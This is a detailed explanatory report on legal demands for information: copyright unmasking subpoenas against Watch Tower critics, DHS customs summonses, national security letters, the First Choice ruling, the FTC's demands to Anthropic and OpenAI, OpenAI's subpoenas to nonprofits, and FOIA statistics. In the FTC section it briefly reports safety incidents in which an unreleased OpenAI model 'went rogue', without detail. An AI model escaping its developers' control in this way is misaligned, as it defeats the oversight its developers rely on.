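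In 2022 a federal judge in California applied both kinds of protection to @CallMeMoneyBags, an anonymous Twitter account that criticised wealthy people in technology, finance and politics. The law firm Proskauer reported that the judge granted Twitter's motion to quash the subpoena. Most of the RIAA's targets had no company contesting the subpoena on their behalf.

Courts are less sympathetic to commercial users. In December 2025 a Maryland court considered a subpoena to GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and hosting, about more than 100 gambling websites accused of using copied software. *Court Authorizes Unmasking Subpoena in Copyright Case*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge saw the sites as commercial speech at most and did not require evidence of infringement for each one, which would have been a heavy burden on the copyright owner. This approach is sensible if all the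 sites run the same software for the same operator, but it would be dangerous if one subpoena covered many unrelated speakers.

A user can't count on the copyright owner to think carefully about fair use before sending a notice. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) describes a September 2026 ruling by a Massachusetts court that an owner may send a notice based on a sincere belief in infringement, even if that belief is unreasonable and self-serving. EFF, which represents the journalists who brought the case, plans to appeal. The ruling concerned the removal of videos, but section 512(h) relies on the same kind of notice. If the ruling stands, a judge's own review of fair use may be the first objective check on the owner's claim.

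### Watch Tower and its critics

The Watch Tower Bible and Tract Society, the publishing organisation of the Jehovah's Witnesses, has tested these protections more than any other requester whose subpoenas have drawn public attention. In his 2022 blog post *Watch Tower’s misuse of copyright to suppress criticism*, the lawyer Paul Alan Levy counted about 72 section 512(h) subpoenas that Watch Tower had obtained since 2017. Many sought the names of current or former members who had posted its texts and videos to explain their concerns. Watch Tower had never used the information it received to file an infringement lawsuit, and the only target it had sued was one it had failed to identify.

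Levy represented that target, so he was not a neutral source. Watch Tower told a court that it had resolved infringements out of court, for example by writing or speaking to the people responsible. This is a legitimate way to enforce a copyright, and it can save both sides the cost of a lawsuit.

But the people who received those messages risked more than a lawsuit. Members who openly dissent may face "disfellowshipping", a form of expulsion after which friends and relatives cut off nearly all contact. Levy reported that Watch Tower began such proceedings against one blogger shortly after a subpoena identified him, though Levy conceded that the organisation might have learned the name elsewhere. Even so, the timing suggests that a name obtained to enforce copyright can be useful for other purposes.

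Two of Watch Tower's critics found lawyers and won. The first was Darkspilver, a lifelong Jehovah's Witness who had shared two items on Reddit in separate posts, a donation advertisement from the back of a Watch Tower magazine and an edited chart of the personal data that the organisation collects. In 2019 a magistrate judge found that the chart was fair use, but ordered Reddit to reveal Darkspilver's identity to Watch Tower's lawyer so that the claim about the advertisement could continue. According to EFF, which represented Darkspilver, this disclosure was subject to strict limits. A district judge then decided that both posts were fair use and cancelled the subpoena.

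The magistrate judge's compromise would give the name only to a lawyer, which makes it less likely to reach a congregation. But it relies on the lawyer to keep the name from the client, and it still exposes someone whose post may turn out to be lawful.

The second winner used the name Kevin McFree. He had made a sarcastic 13-minute YouTube video with excerpts from a Watch Tower film that a confidential source had given him before its release. A New York judge quashed the subpoena in 2022, again because of fair use. Watch Tower did not appeal, but it had already filed a separate infringement lawsuit against McFree. He had told the organisation that he could not find a lawyer to take that case for free.

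Levy then joined the defence. He later wrote that Watch Tower wanted to use the lawsuit to find out how McFree had obtained the film, which would have helped it trace leaks from its headquarters. The judge was sceptical and refused to set aside time for that inquiry. Watch Tower eventually dropped the lawsuit for good, which protected McFree but meant that no court ruled to stop the organisation from doing the same thing again. Levy noted that it had filed no new subpoenas since he entered the case, but said it was too early to tell whether it had been deterred.

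### Two rulings in the summer of 2026

In December 2025 Watch Tower obtained subpoenas to Google and Cloudflare for the identity of another lifelong Jehovah's Witness, known in court as J. Doe. Techdirt's *The Jehovah’s Witnesses Are Back Abusing Copyright Law To Unmask Their Critics* describes the subpoenas as part of a deliberate policy against dissent, though the article relies heavily on Watch Tower's opponents in court.

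The Google subpoena concerned one document, a machine translation of a Watch Tower pamphlet. Somebody had posted the pamphlet in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, to a Reddit forum for doubting and former Jehovah's Witnesses. It was expected to reveal changes in the disfellowshipping policy, so Doe ran it through Google Translate and shared the result. Google disabled access to the translation the day after Watch Tower complained in July 2025, more than four months before the subpoena. EFF's *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Quash Subpoena* argues that because the pamphlet is free, it has no market that a rough translation could harm. It also says that Doe learned of the subpoena from a YouTube video.

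The Cloudflare subpoena concerned a much larger project, an online archive Doe had built of Watch Tower publications going back to 1890, with software for tracking how often particular words, phrases and Bible citations appeared. Doe (2026), in *Declaration of J. Doe in Support of Motion to Quash Subpoena*, said that the official versions were incomplete and that some had changed. For example, a 1989 magazine predicted that missionary work would be finished in the 20th century, but a later version said "our day" instead.

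On July 21, 2026, a New York federal court refused to quash the Cloudflare subpoena. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the court accepted that Doe's software was transformative and that the site was not commercial. But it objected to publishing the complete texts, because Doe could have posted only the passages under discussion or shared the full works privately, and the software kept working after the archive went offline. The court thought Watch Tower had not proved any economic harm, but that this was not enough to establish fair use so early in the case. Mealey's *New York Federal Judge Finds Fair Use Showing Too Weak To Quash* (2026) adds that the judge found that Watch Tower had a concrete claim of infringement and genuinely needed Doe's name to sue.

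The court was probably right that the archive was harder to defend than a short clip, but a reader checking whether an organisation has rewritten its past needs more than the passages a critic selects. The court also treated the dispute as fairly ordinary, although Watch Tower had a long record of obtaining names and then not suing the people it identified.

Less than a month earlier, a California court had reached the opposite result in a case about a Reddit user. The user had posted 27 seconds of a TikTok livestream by a man named Shafiei, with a paragraph criticising his language. Reddit refused to remove the post and resisted the subpoena. The court agreed that the post was fair use, because the clip was what the user was criticising and was a tiny part of the output of Shafiei, who streamed for up to 16 hours a day. Shafiei argued that the post might put people off watching him. The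 court answered that losing viewers because of criticism is not a harm that copyright law recognises.

The two decisions are compatible on fair use, since one person copied far less than the other (seconds, compared with a library). But they suggest that a critic who gathers a lot of evidence is easier to unmask than one who posts a quick insult. Goldman's blog predicted an appeal in the Cloudflare case, but by early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report of an appeal, or of a ruling on the Google subpoena.

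### Did abuse fall or move?

Much of the effort to identify file sharers moved to John Doe lawsuits. Many were already pending around the country by the time of the *Charter* decision, and *Sony* was a single lawsuit against 40 unnamed people. Suing people in groups reduces the cost of obtaining each name, but it also means that a judge may consider the evidence against dozens or hundreds of strangers at once. The copyright trolls of the following decade used the same method, so *Verizon* did not end the business of demanding settlements.

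The narrowing may still have helped. Judges can attach conditions to John Doe subpoenas, and trolls might have sent far more demands without that check. The size of this benefit is uncertain because nobody can measure the lawsuits and settlements that didn't happen.

Requests also shifted to other companies. Under *Cox*, whether a company can be subpoenaed depends on what it did with the material, not on what kind of company it is. Cloudflare's position is arguable because it passes traffic between websites and their visitors but also keeps temporary copies. The operator of Mangajikan, the manga piracy site, argued in the Northern District of California that Cloudflare had only carried the traffic. TorrentFreak reported that the argument failed because of the temporary copies. In Doe's case, the New York court barely examined the question, even though Doe had sworn that Cloudflare did not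 host the archive.

An independent filmmaker has since gone through Cloudflare to try to identify people connected to several private file-sharing sites. According to TorrentFreak's *Filmmaker Tries to Unmask Private Torrent Tracker Owners through Cloudflare*, the filmmaker gave copyright protection as the purpose but did not explain what that would involve.

These companies don't always give users time to object. GoDaddy received the subpoena about the gambling sites on June 3, 2025 and had to respond by June 16, but it did not tell the operator until July 25, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge: GoDaddy Must Unmask Owners of 100+ “Copyright-Infringing” Domains*. The operator went to court five days later. The judge excused the late filing because the delay was GoDaddy's fault, but excusing a late filing helps a user only if the company hasn't already handed over the name.

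Judicial review has worked well for critics when it has happened, but it seldom happens. Levy wrote that nearly all of Watch Tower's targets had failed to find a lawyer and had censored themselves. A wealthy requester can lose the occasional contested case and still get most of the names it wants. Watch Tower's subpoenas appear to have stopped for a few years after McFree's victory, which suggests that a determined opponent can deter even a frequent requester, at least for a while.

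Doe's experience shows that a subpoena can deter speech before any judge rules. Doe had little money for a lawyer and did not speak to EFF until more than three weeks after learning of the demand. By March 2026, four months before the decision, Doe had taken down the archive. In a sworn statement, Doe said they would never have published the material if they had known their name might come out. Doe had an interest in saying so, but removing years of work is better evidence of a chilling effect than a prediction of one would be. Someone else had reposted a copy on a different website, where Doe had no control over it.

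## Subpoenas that agencies and lawyers issue without a judge

A court clerk looks at the papers before signing a copyright subpoena, but a federal agency's own officials can sign its demands for records, and no court is involved unless someone objects. Lawyers can issue similar demands once a lawsuit is under way. In 2025 and 2026, immigration officials used such demands to look for anonymous critics, the FTC used them to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers sent them to nonprofits that had criticised the company.

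### How an administrative subpoena works

Congress gives an agency the power to demand records for a stated purpose, such as collecting import duties. An official decides that certain records would help, fills in a subpoena form and sends it to whoever has them. The form orders the holder to comply by a deadline and usually warns of penalties. But in most cases the agency can't punish a refusal itself. It has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the holder can be punished for contempt only for disobeying the judge's order. Lawyers call such a subpoena "non-self-executing".

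Many demands never reach a judge, because the holder can comply at once and often has little reason to refuse. If the holder refuses, the judge applies the lenient *Morton Salt* test, mostly checking whether the agency has the authority to demand the records and whether they are relevant.

Agencies have good reasons for wanting this power. Requiring strong evidence first would mainly protect people who hide their wrongdoing well, and agencies also want to act quickly. In 2023 the FTC approved a standing resolution to "streamline" its staff's demands in investigations of AI products, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. The commissioners kept control over when to issue the demands.

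Evidence can be lost during a delay if a company deletes its logs after 30 days. This is a stronger argument for letting an agency order the company to preserve its records immediately than for requiring immediate disclosure, because the company could preserve the records while a judge considers an objection.

Requiring a judge to approve every demand might also add little scrutiny. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, former officials and experts estimated that the Department of Homeland Security issues thousands of administrative subpoenas a year, possibly tens of thousands, and that mid-level officials often approve them quickly. Judges who faced that many requests might not read them much more carefully.

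### The customs summons and the Twitter account

One of DHS's subpoena powers comes from a customs law, section 1509 of title 19 of the U.S. Code (*Examination of books and witnesses*). It lets officials demand records to check import declarations, work out who owes duty or fines, and check compliance with the other laws that the customs service administers. They can demand records from a third party only if the records are about banned goods or are import records that the law requires people to keep.

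In March 2017, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of DHS, used this power against the anonymous Twitter account @ALT_USCIS. It was one of many "alt" accounts that appeared during the first Trump administration, and it had more than 200,000 followers. CBP suspected that a government employee ran it and demanded the user's phone numbers, mailing addresses and IP addresses. Twitter sued on April 6, and CBP withdrew the summons the next day.

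CBP had also asked the DHS Office of Inspector General for help with its inquiry into the account, according to a letter from that office. The office investigated CBP instead. Government Executive's *IG Cites Homeland Security for Abusing Its Power, Blocking Negative Report* (2017) notes that the office had already established that the account was not releasing classified material.

The DHS Office of Inspector General reported the results in *CBP's Use of Examination and Summons Authority Under 19 U.S.C. § 1509* (2017). CBP said it had wanted the name to investigate possible crimes by its own officials, including murder, theft and corruption. Because such crimes have nothing to do with imports, the inspector general concluded that CBP might have exceeded its authority.

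The problem went beyond Twitter. CBP's internal affairs office had a policy against using these summonses in drug-smuggling cases, but used them in such cases at least 43 times between January 2015 and May 2017, about 20% of all the summonses it issued. It also used one to get records from Craigslist about a Border Patrol agent accused of trying to sell government night-vision goggles, and several more to investigate employees who had allegedly lied to get sick leave. The inspector general blamed a poor understanding of the rules. That is plausible, because nobody outside the agency was checking how it used the summonses, so staff had little reason to learn the limits.

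CBP promised to train its agents and to have a lawyer and several managers review each internal affairs summons. A draft directive restated the statute's limit on demands to third parties, including social media companies. If the customs laws do not require anyone to keep a record, CBP needs probable cause to believe that the record concerns banned imports. CBP also agreed to examine its past use of the summonses, but it gave the inspector general no evidence that it had. CBP set the new review steps only for itself, and another DHS agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has the same summons power.

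### What happened to the subpoenas on EFF's list

In 2025 DHS began using administrative subpoenas to identify people who criticised or monitored its immigration raids. EFF has compiled a list of these demands to technology companies from news reports, court cases and company disclosures. Seven of the 15 entries are customs summonses.

| Outcome | All entries | Customs summonses only |
|---|---|---|
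| DHS withdrew the demand | 9 | 4 |
| DHS withdrew some of several demands | 1 | 0 |
| The company disclosed data | 3 | 1 |
| Still contested | 2 | 2 |

EFF says its list is incomplete, and the list over-represents contested cases because a subpoena usually becomes public only when a user learns of it and goes to court, or when a company reports it. Outsiders may never learn of the subpoenas that companies quietly comply with, so the list doesn't show that most subpoenas fail. Reddit alone received 21 administrative subpoenas from DHS in the second half of 2025, more than the whole list contains. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project also cites a *New York Times* report that DHS had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas in recent months, and that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some.

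The list is better evidence of what happens when someone resists a demand. DHS withdrew one demand for the names behind six accounts that documented immigration activity in Southern California, and two demands about a community watch group in Pennsylvania. No entry records a judge ruling for or against DHS.

The three disclosures show how little time a subject may have before a company discloses their data. Google gave ICE data about Amandla Thomas-Johnson, an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, about five weeks after the date of the subpoena. PayPal and Venmo took 13 days to disclose data about a racial justice organisation in Minnesota. T-Mobile received a customs summons about the journalist Georgia Fort and others on April 12, 2026, and disclosed the data the same day.

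### Withdrawn before a judge can rule

In October 2025 a retired man in Philadelphia emailed a government lawyer about an immigrant's case and asked the lawyer to apply "common sense and decency". Within hours DHS sent Google a subpoena for his details, and federal agents later came to his home, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026). He asked a court to quash the subpoena on February 2, 2026. DHS withdrew the subpoena three days later, which left nothing to quash, so he dropped his motion. He told the court he still had no assurance that DHS hadn't made other demands or wouldn't investigate him in future. His lawyers knew of five such cases.

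Withdrawal benefits both sides in the short term. The user stays anonymous, and DHS avoids a decision that could limit its later subpoenas. But it doesn't protect other users. Courts normally decide only live disputes, so a withdrawal usually ends the case without a ruling, and DHS can send a similar demand to another company the next day. EFF points out that no court has upheld the use of the customs law to unmask critics, but the withdrawals have also kept courts from ruling that this use is illegal.

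DHS has repeatedly withdrawn subpoenas after they were challenged, which suggests that it sends demands it doesn't expect to defend. Dropping a bad subpoena is still better than fighting for it, and in some cases the department may have honestly reconsidered.

DHS has a safety argument. It calls posting footage of its officers online "doxing", which means exposing someone's personal details so that others can harass them. One target on EFF's list had posted an officer's address information, although it was already public. The government can legitimately investigate threats against its staff, but a customs law is a strange basis for doing so. The argument is much weaker for the Southern California accounts. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *DHS Withdraws Subpoena Seeking to Unmask Instagram Users*, one of them had reposted a video of a Border Patrol agent working in public. DHS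 gave the users 10 days to find lawyers and go to court.

A user who defeats a summons can still face a second demand from an office with more power. In two of the customs cases, including the one about the officer's address, a grand jury subpoena replaced the withdrawn summons. Prosecutors use grand jury subpoenas in criminal investigations, also without a judge's approval in advance.

Companies could stop much of this by refusing to comply until DHS gets a court order. In March 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress urged ten large companies to do that. EFF used FOIA to ask how many customs summonses DHS had sent and who had approved them. It received no decision within the legal deadline and sued in April.

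### National security letters

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has a more secretive version of this power, the national security letter. In a terrorism or espionage investigation, a senior FBI official can sign a letter demanding certain telephone, internet, bank or credit records. The Patriot Act of 2001 made the letters much easier to use. It let the heads of local field offices sign them, and officials no longer needed specific facts linking the records to a suspected foreign agent, only a statement that the records were relevant to an investigation.

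The Justice Department's inspector general reported in March 2007 that the number of requests had risen from about 8,500 in 2000 to more than 47,000 in 2005. The inspector general checked 77 investigation files and found that 17 contained possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The FBI had also obtained telephone records with more than 700 "exigent letters", in which it claimed an emergency and often promised a subpoena would follow. In many cases there was no emergency. As at CBP a decade later, the inspector general mostly found carelessness and confusion about the rules, and no outsider had been in a position to notice these problems.

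Secrecy made the problem worse, because the letters normally came with a gag order that stopped a company from telling the customer or complaining in public. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that if a company objected to a gag, the government had to justify it in court. Congress wrote this procedure into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which also led the FBI to review old gag orders at set points. These reforms make the gags easier to challenge and less likely to last forever, but the FBI can still issue a letter without a judge's approval.

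### *First Choice* and the harm of being asked

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in April 2026 that the recipient of a subpoena can have grounds to complain before a judge enforces it, even if the subpoena has no force until then. The ruling applies at least to demands that threaten freedom of association.

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and does not provide or refer for abortions. The state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, was investigating whether it had misled donors and clients. He had some grounds for concern, since First Choice ran different websites for donors and the public (Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*). His subpoena demanded donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and employers. First Choice sued in federal court, but two lower courts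 held that it had suffered no injury because no court had ordered it to comply.

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed that result and sent the case back to the appeals court. Justice Gorsuch, writing for all nine justices, reasoned that donors who fear exposure may stop giving as soon as the state asks for their names, so the injury begins with the demand and lasts as long as the demand does. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) note in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that First Choice had submitted sworn statements that the subpoena made donors less likely to give.

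The state replied that it wanted only some of the donors' names and had agreed to keep them confidential. Gorsuch answered that these limits affected how badly the subpoena burdened First Choice's rights, not whether it burdened them. Confidentiality reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, because some donors may fear the officials who read the list more than they fear the public.

The Court decided only that First Choice could bring its lawsuit, as King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) points out, and the state could still win. Mother Jones overstated the ruling by reporting it as a finding that New Jersey's efforts violated the First Amendment.

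The Court also left open whether the threat of enforcement is enough when a demand does not affect freedom of association. A reprinted analysis from Law360 (2026) calls this question critical for recipients other than charities protecting their donors. It will matter to AI companies, which are more likely to object that a demand is expensive to meet or would expose trade secrets.

Even a recipient with a strong case may lose the chance to argue it in federal court. The state can ask its own courts to enforce the subpoena, and a final judgment there may block the federal lawsuit if it comes first. The VDARE Foundation, an anti-immigration group, sued New York's attorney general in federal court. The attorney general then won in state court, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that the state judgment barred VDARE's earlier lawsuit. Law360 warns that states can still use this tactic.

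Greenfield and colleagues expect that donors will be able to challenge such subpoenas, probably under pseudonyms. That would help people whose records are held by someone unwilling to fight the subpoena, if they learn of it in time. The decision probably helps less when DHS withdraws a subpoena, because the injury Gorsuch described lasts only while the demand is outstanding. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had supported First Choice because they feared officials could use similar subpoenas against journalists and protesters. EFF's list includes examples of both uses.

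### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of administrative subpoena. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

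The FTC enforces consumer protection law and has no general power to police AI safety. But it can investigate whether a company treated its users unfairly or deceived them, and an obvious way to look for deception is to compare the company's marketing with its incident files. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency opened the investigation before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. The FTC's demands could reach records that the public cannot get, but its investigations are normally confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case.

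OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no public response from Anthropic. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was presenting its planned share offering to investors. Anthropic had already warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

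Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, suggests that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm its warning. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because OpenAI also received a document demand, and the FTC said that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify, though it did not name them. Still, the suspicion is hard to dismiss entirely, because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's task force on AI. The demands would probably pass the *Morton Salt* test whatever the motive.

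The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the FTC plans to send demands to outside AI organisations later. A demand to METR could seek its records about the companies whose models it tests, and METR has far less money than those companies to spend on resisting a subpoena. Developers might also share less with outside testers if they expected the files to end up with a regulator. That would be a loss for safety, but there is no public evidence so far that developers are doing this.

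In 2025 the FTC used a separate power to order chatbot makers to provide information for a study. The agency can use what it learns from such a study to open an investigation or assist an existing one (Claims Journal, 2025). It had been investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT since 2023. Reusing the answers saves the agency from asking for the same facts twice, but it also gives companies a reason to answer research questions as cautiously as they would answer an accusation.

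### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has also made such demands itself. In its 2025 legal battle with Elon Musk, one of its founders, its lawyers could subpoena outsiders without asking the judge. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the demands too broad and said they looked like intimidation.

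The best-known recipient was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. Encode had opposed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and had helped draft SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. In August 2025 OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy knocking on the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

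The company also asked about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. Calvin believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them. The Decoder quotes him as saying that Musk does not fund Encode and that "we've never spoken to him."

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, so OpenAI wanted to know about possible conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

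Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk and money fairly well. It fits the demand for everything Calvin had written privately about SB 53 less well, because OpenAI's dispute with Musk was not about the bill. OpenAI may have hoped to find evidence that Musk was coordinating the campaign, but a request limited to messages with Musk or his associates would have served that purpose. The demand therefore looks excessive, though this does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone.

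The subpoenas do not seem to have stopped Calvin's work. He waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to tell the full story because, he said, he had not wanted to distract from the bill. As a lawyer, he was unusually well placed to respond. A small group without a lawyer may not know that it can hold off a subpoena with a written objection, and hiring a lawyer costs money even if the requester never goes to court.

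## Freedom of information requests that need no reason

Administrative subpoenas let the government demand records from private holders, while FOIA lets the public demand records from federal agencies. A FOIA requester needs no reason, not even the "curiosity" that the FTC had in the salt case. But agencies hold many records about companies and private individuals, so a request to an agency can seek information about them.

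### From request to lawsuit

The U.S. Code requires a request to reasonably describe the records and follow the agency's published rules. It sets few limits on who may ask, one of which bars intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments.

The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. It can pause this period once to ask the requester for information, and again if it needs to settle a question about fees. In unusual circumstances it can take another ten working days. If it needs more time than that, it must let the requester narrow the request or agree on a different date.

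The agency can withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions. These cover classified information, internal personnel rules, records that another law keeps secret, trade secrets and confidential commercial information (Exemption 4), privileged internal discussions, personal privacy, some law enforcement records, reports on banks, and geological data about wells. Since 2016, an agency can withhold exempt information only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. If it can't release all of a record, it must consider releasing part of it, as the Department of Justice explains in its guide to the act.

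If the agency refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has 20 working days to answer. The requester can also ask a federal office for mediation. As a last step, the requester can sue. The judge considers the question afresh, can read the records in private, and makes the agency justify withholding them. If the requester substantially wins, the judge can order the government to pay the legal fees. A requester can also sue without appealing first if the agency misses its deadline. Suing is slow and expensive, so the deadline helps organisations with lawyers most.

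### Why the law ignores motive

Grassley recalled in *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (2016) that before FOIA, people had to justify their requests for records. The earlier law let agencies reserve records for people "properly and directly concerned", which gave officials an easy way to turn away critics. Under FOIA, officials must base a refusal on the record itself.

Ignoring requesters' motives also saves officials work. If they asked for a reason, they would have to decide whether to believe it, and a requester with a bad reason could invent a better one. The check would achieve little anyway, because FOIA does not limit how requesters use records. They can publish a record, sell it or give it to someone the agency would have refused.

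A requester's motive does affect the fee. Commercial requesters can be charged for finding, reviewing and copying records. Journalists, universities and scientific institutions pay only for copying, and everyone else pays for searching and copying. Noncommercial requesters get two hours of searching or 100 pages free, and an agency must waive or reduce the fee if disclosure would contribute significantly to public understanding of government and isn't mainly in the requester's commercial interest. An agency that misjudges a requester's motive may therefore overcharge them, but the mistake doesn't keep them from getting the record unless they can't afford the fee.

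### Kwoka's study of who asks

Congress expected journalists to be among the main users of the Freedom of Information Act. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor, tested this with the logs in which agencies record each request. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, she asked for logs from nearly two dozen agencies that had each reported more than 1,000 requests in fiscal year 2013. Only six supplied complete data that she could use.

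| Agency | Requests in 2013 | Commercial share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency, which buys military supplies | 4,420 | 96% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 9,737 | 79% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 10,167 | 75% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 12,091 | 69% |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,198 | Just over a third |
| FTC | 1,538 | About a third |

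*Inside FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016) first puts the commercial share of FOIA requests to the FDA at 85% and later at "a full three-quarters". The 85% looks like a slip. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it matches Jotwell's account of Kwoka's main study and the 74.9% on slides that Kwoka (2022) prepared for testimony about fees.

Many of these requesters were resellers, companies that obtain records in bulk and sell access to them. Resellers were the most frequent requesters at the FDA. One of them, FDA News, charged $997 a year for access to the agency's factory inspection forms, or $117 for a single form. Another reseller, Day & Day, sold a database of military purchasing records for $1,800 a year. Merck was the only drug company that made frequent requests to the FDA, and more than 80% of its 373 requests were about what others had requested. Competitors can evidently learn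 from each other's requests as well as from the records.

The public paid most of the cost of FOIA requests to the FDA. In 2013, the agency spent $33.6 million on FOIA and recovered about $328,000 from commercial requesters, even though they made three-quarters of the requests it received. It charged nothing for over 40% of commercial requests.

The six agencies are not typical of the whole government. Kwoka's slides cover 60 agencies that received 73% of all federal requests in fiscal year 2016. Businesses made 8% of those requests and the news media 2%, while 67% came from people seeking records about themselves. Kwoka roughly estimates that requests for immigration files made up more than half of all federal requests. People who use FOIA to get medical, immigration or investigation files that affect their lives are hardly abusing it, but Congress had public oversight in mind when it passed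 the law.

An agency that collected AI companies' safety records would probably attract requesters more like the FDA's. Rivals, investors and law firms would have obvious reasons to request the records, and would tend to do so more often than journalists.

Kwoka argues that commercial requests may crowd out journalists. Jotwell's reviewer calls this point contested, and the logs can't settle it because they don't record requests that journalists decided not to make. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press provides some indirect support by quoting a Senate witness who thought long waits were probably the biggest factor deterring journalists from using the law. But commercial requests are only one cause of those waits.

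### 1.7 million requests and a growing backlog

The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) reports a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025, up 14% in a year and more than double the number in 2015. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of them. Agencies closed about 1.64 million requests, also a record, but 339,671 requests were overdue at the end of the year, 27% more than a year earlier. Even requests classed as simple took an average of 49 days.

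Answering requests cost about $661 million, including $51 million for litigation. That is roughly $400 per closed request, of which fees recovered about $1.50.

Agencies decided what to release in about half of the requests they closed. They released everything in 19% of those cases, part of the records in 75% and nothing in 6%. Most of the other requests ended because the agency found no records or the request was improper. The two privacy exemptions made up 61% of the exemptions agencies cited, and Exemption 4 made up less than 1%. Exemption 4's small share is weak evidence of how well the law protects companies, since immigration files dominate the totals and rarely contain trade secrets.

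Agencies' full-time FOIA staff fell from about 5,600 to 4,800 in a year, and the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) notes that the Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA team. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* cites a *Washington Post* finding that agencies had linked staff cuts to weaker FOIA responses in at least 26 court cases. A government can therefore weaken a right to records by employing too few people to answer requests, without changing the law or refusing anyone.

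### Burdensome and AI-generated requests

The FOIA Advisory Committee, which brings together officials and outside experts, had a subcommittee study burdensome requests during its 2024–2026 term. The subcommittee ran an online survey from January to March 2026, recruiting people through a professional association and then through the agency contacts listed on FOIA.gov. Of the 211 who responded, 193 were eligible because they had handled federal requests within the past three years. Most questions were open-ended. The respondents were volunteers, so people with strong complaints may be over-represented.

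Two-thirds of respondents were moderately or extremely concerned about the volume of requests. When asked what made a request vexatious or unduly burdensome, they most often mentioned breadth, volume and vagueness. Some also described bad faith, while others described requests that were merely useless, including one that consisted entirely of the word "hello".

Respondents were less sure about AI. While 46% said they had received AI-generated requests, 50% didn't know and 4% said they had not. The survey asked those who had received them to estimate their share of the total:

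| Estimated share of requests generated by AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 58% |
| 11–25% | 26% |
| 26–50% | 10% |
| 51–75% | 6% |

Respondents were guessing whether AI wrote the requests, based on stilted language, slightly wrong legal citations, and requests that arrived seconds apart. One reported receiving 100 within seconds. But the FOIA Advisory Committee subcommittee points out that people have used letter generators and automated scripts for years, so speed is much better evidence of automation than of AI. An AI-written request that someone checked and sent on its own would be much harder to spot.

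British officials describe something similar. *A Request Too Far* (Cuillier, Kimball and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who handle UK requests. Of the 74 who answered the question about AI, 26 believed they had received such requests, 31 had not and 17 were unsure. Those who estimated what share of requests these made up put it between 0.1% and 10%. Respondents described bursts rather than a constant stream, including one of 150 requests in 24 hours.

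Neither survey shows that AI has overwhelmed the system yet, although the effort needed to send a request is falling much faster than the effort needed to answer one. AI could also improve some requests. Officials complain most about vague requests, and a person without a lawyer could use a chatbot to work out which records to ask for.

### Requests aimed at researchers

A few targeted requests can cause more trouble than a large batch. In 2011 the American Tradition Institute, a group that opposed climate regulation, used Virginia's freedom of information law to ask the University of Virginia for the emails of Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had left the university in 2005. The university released about 1,800 emails and withheld about 12,000.

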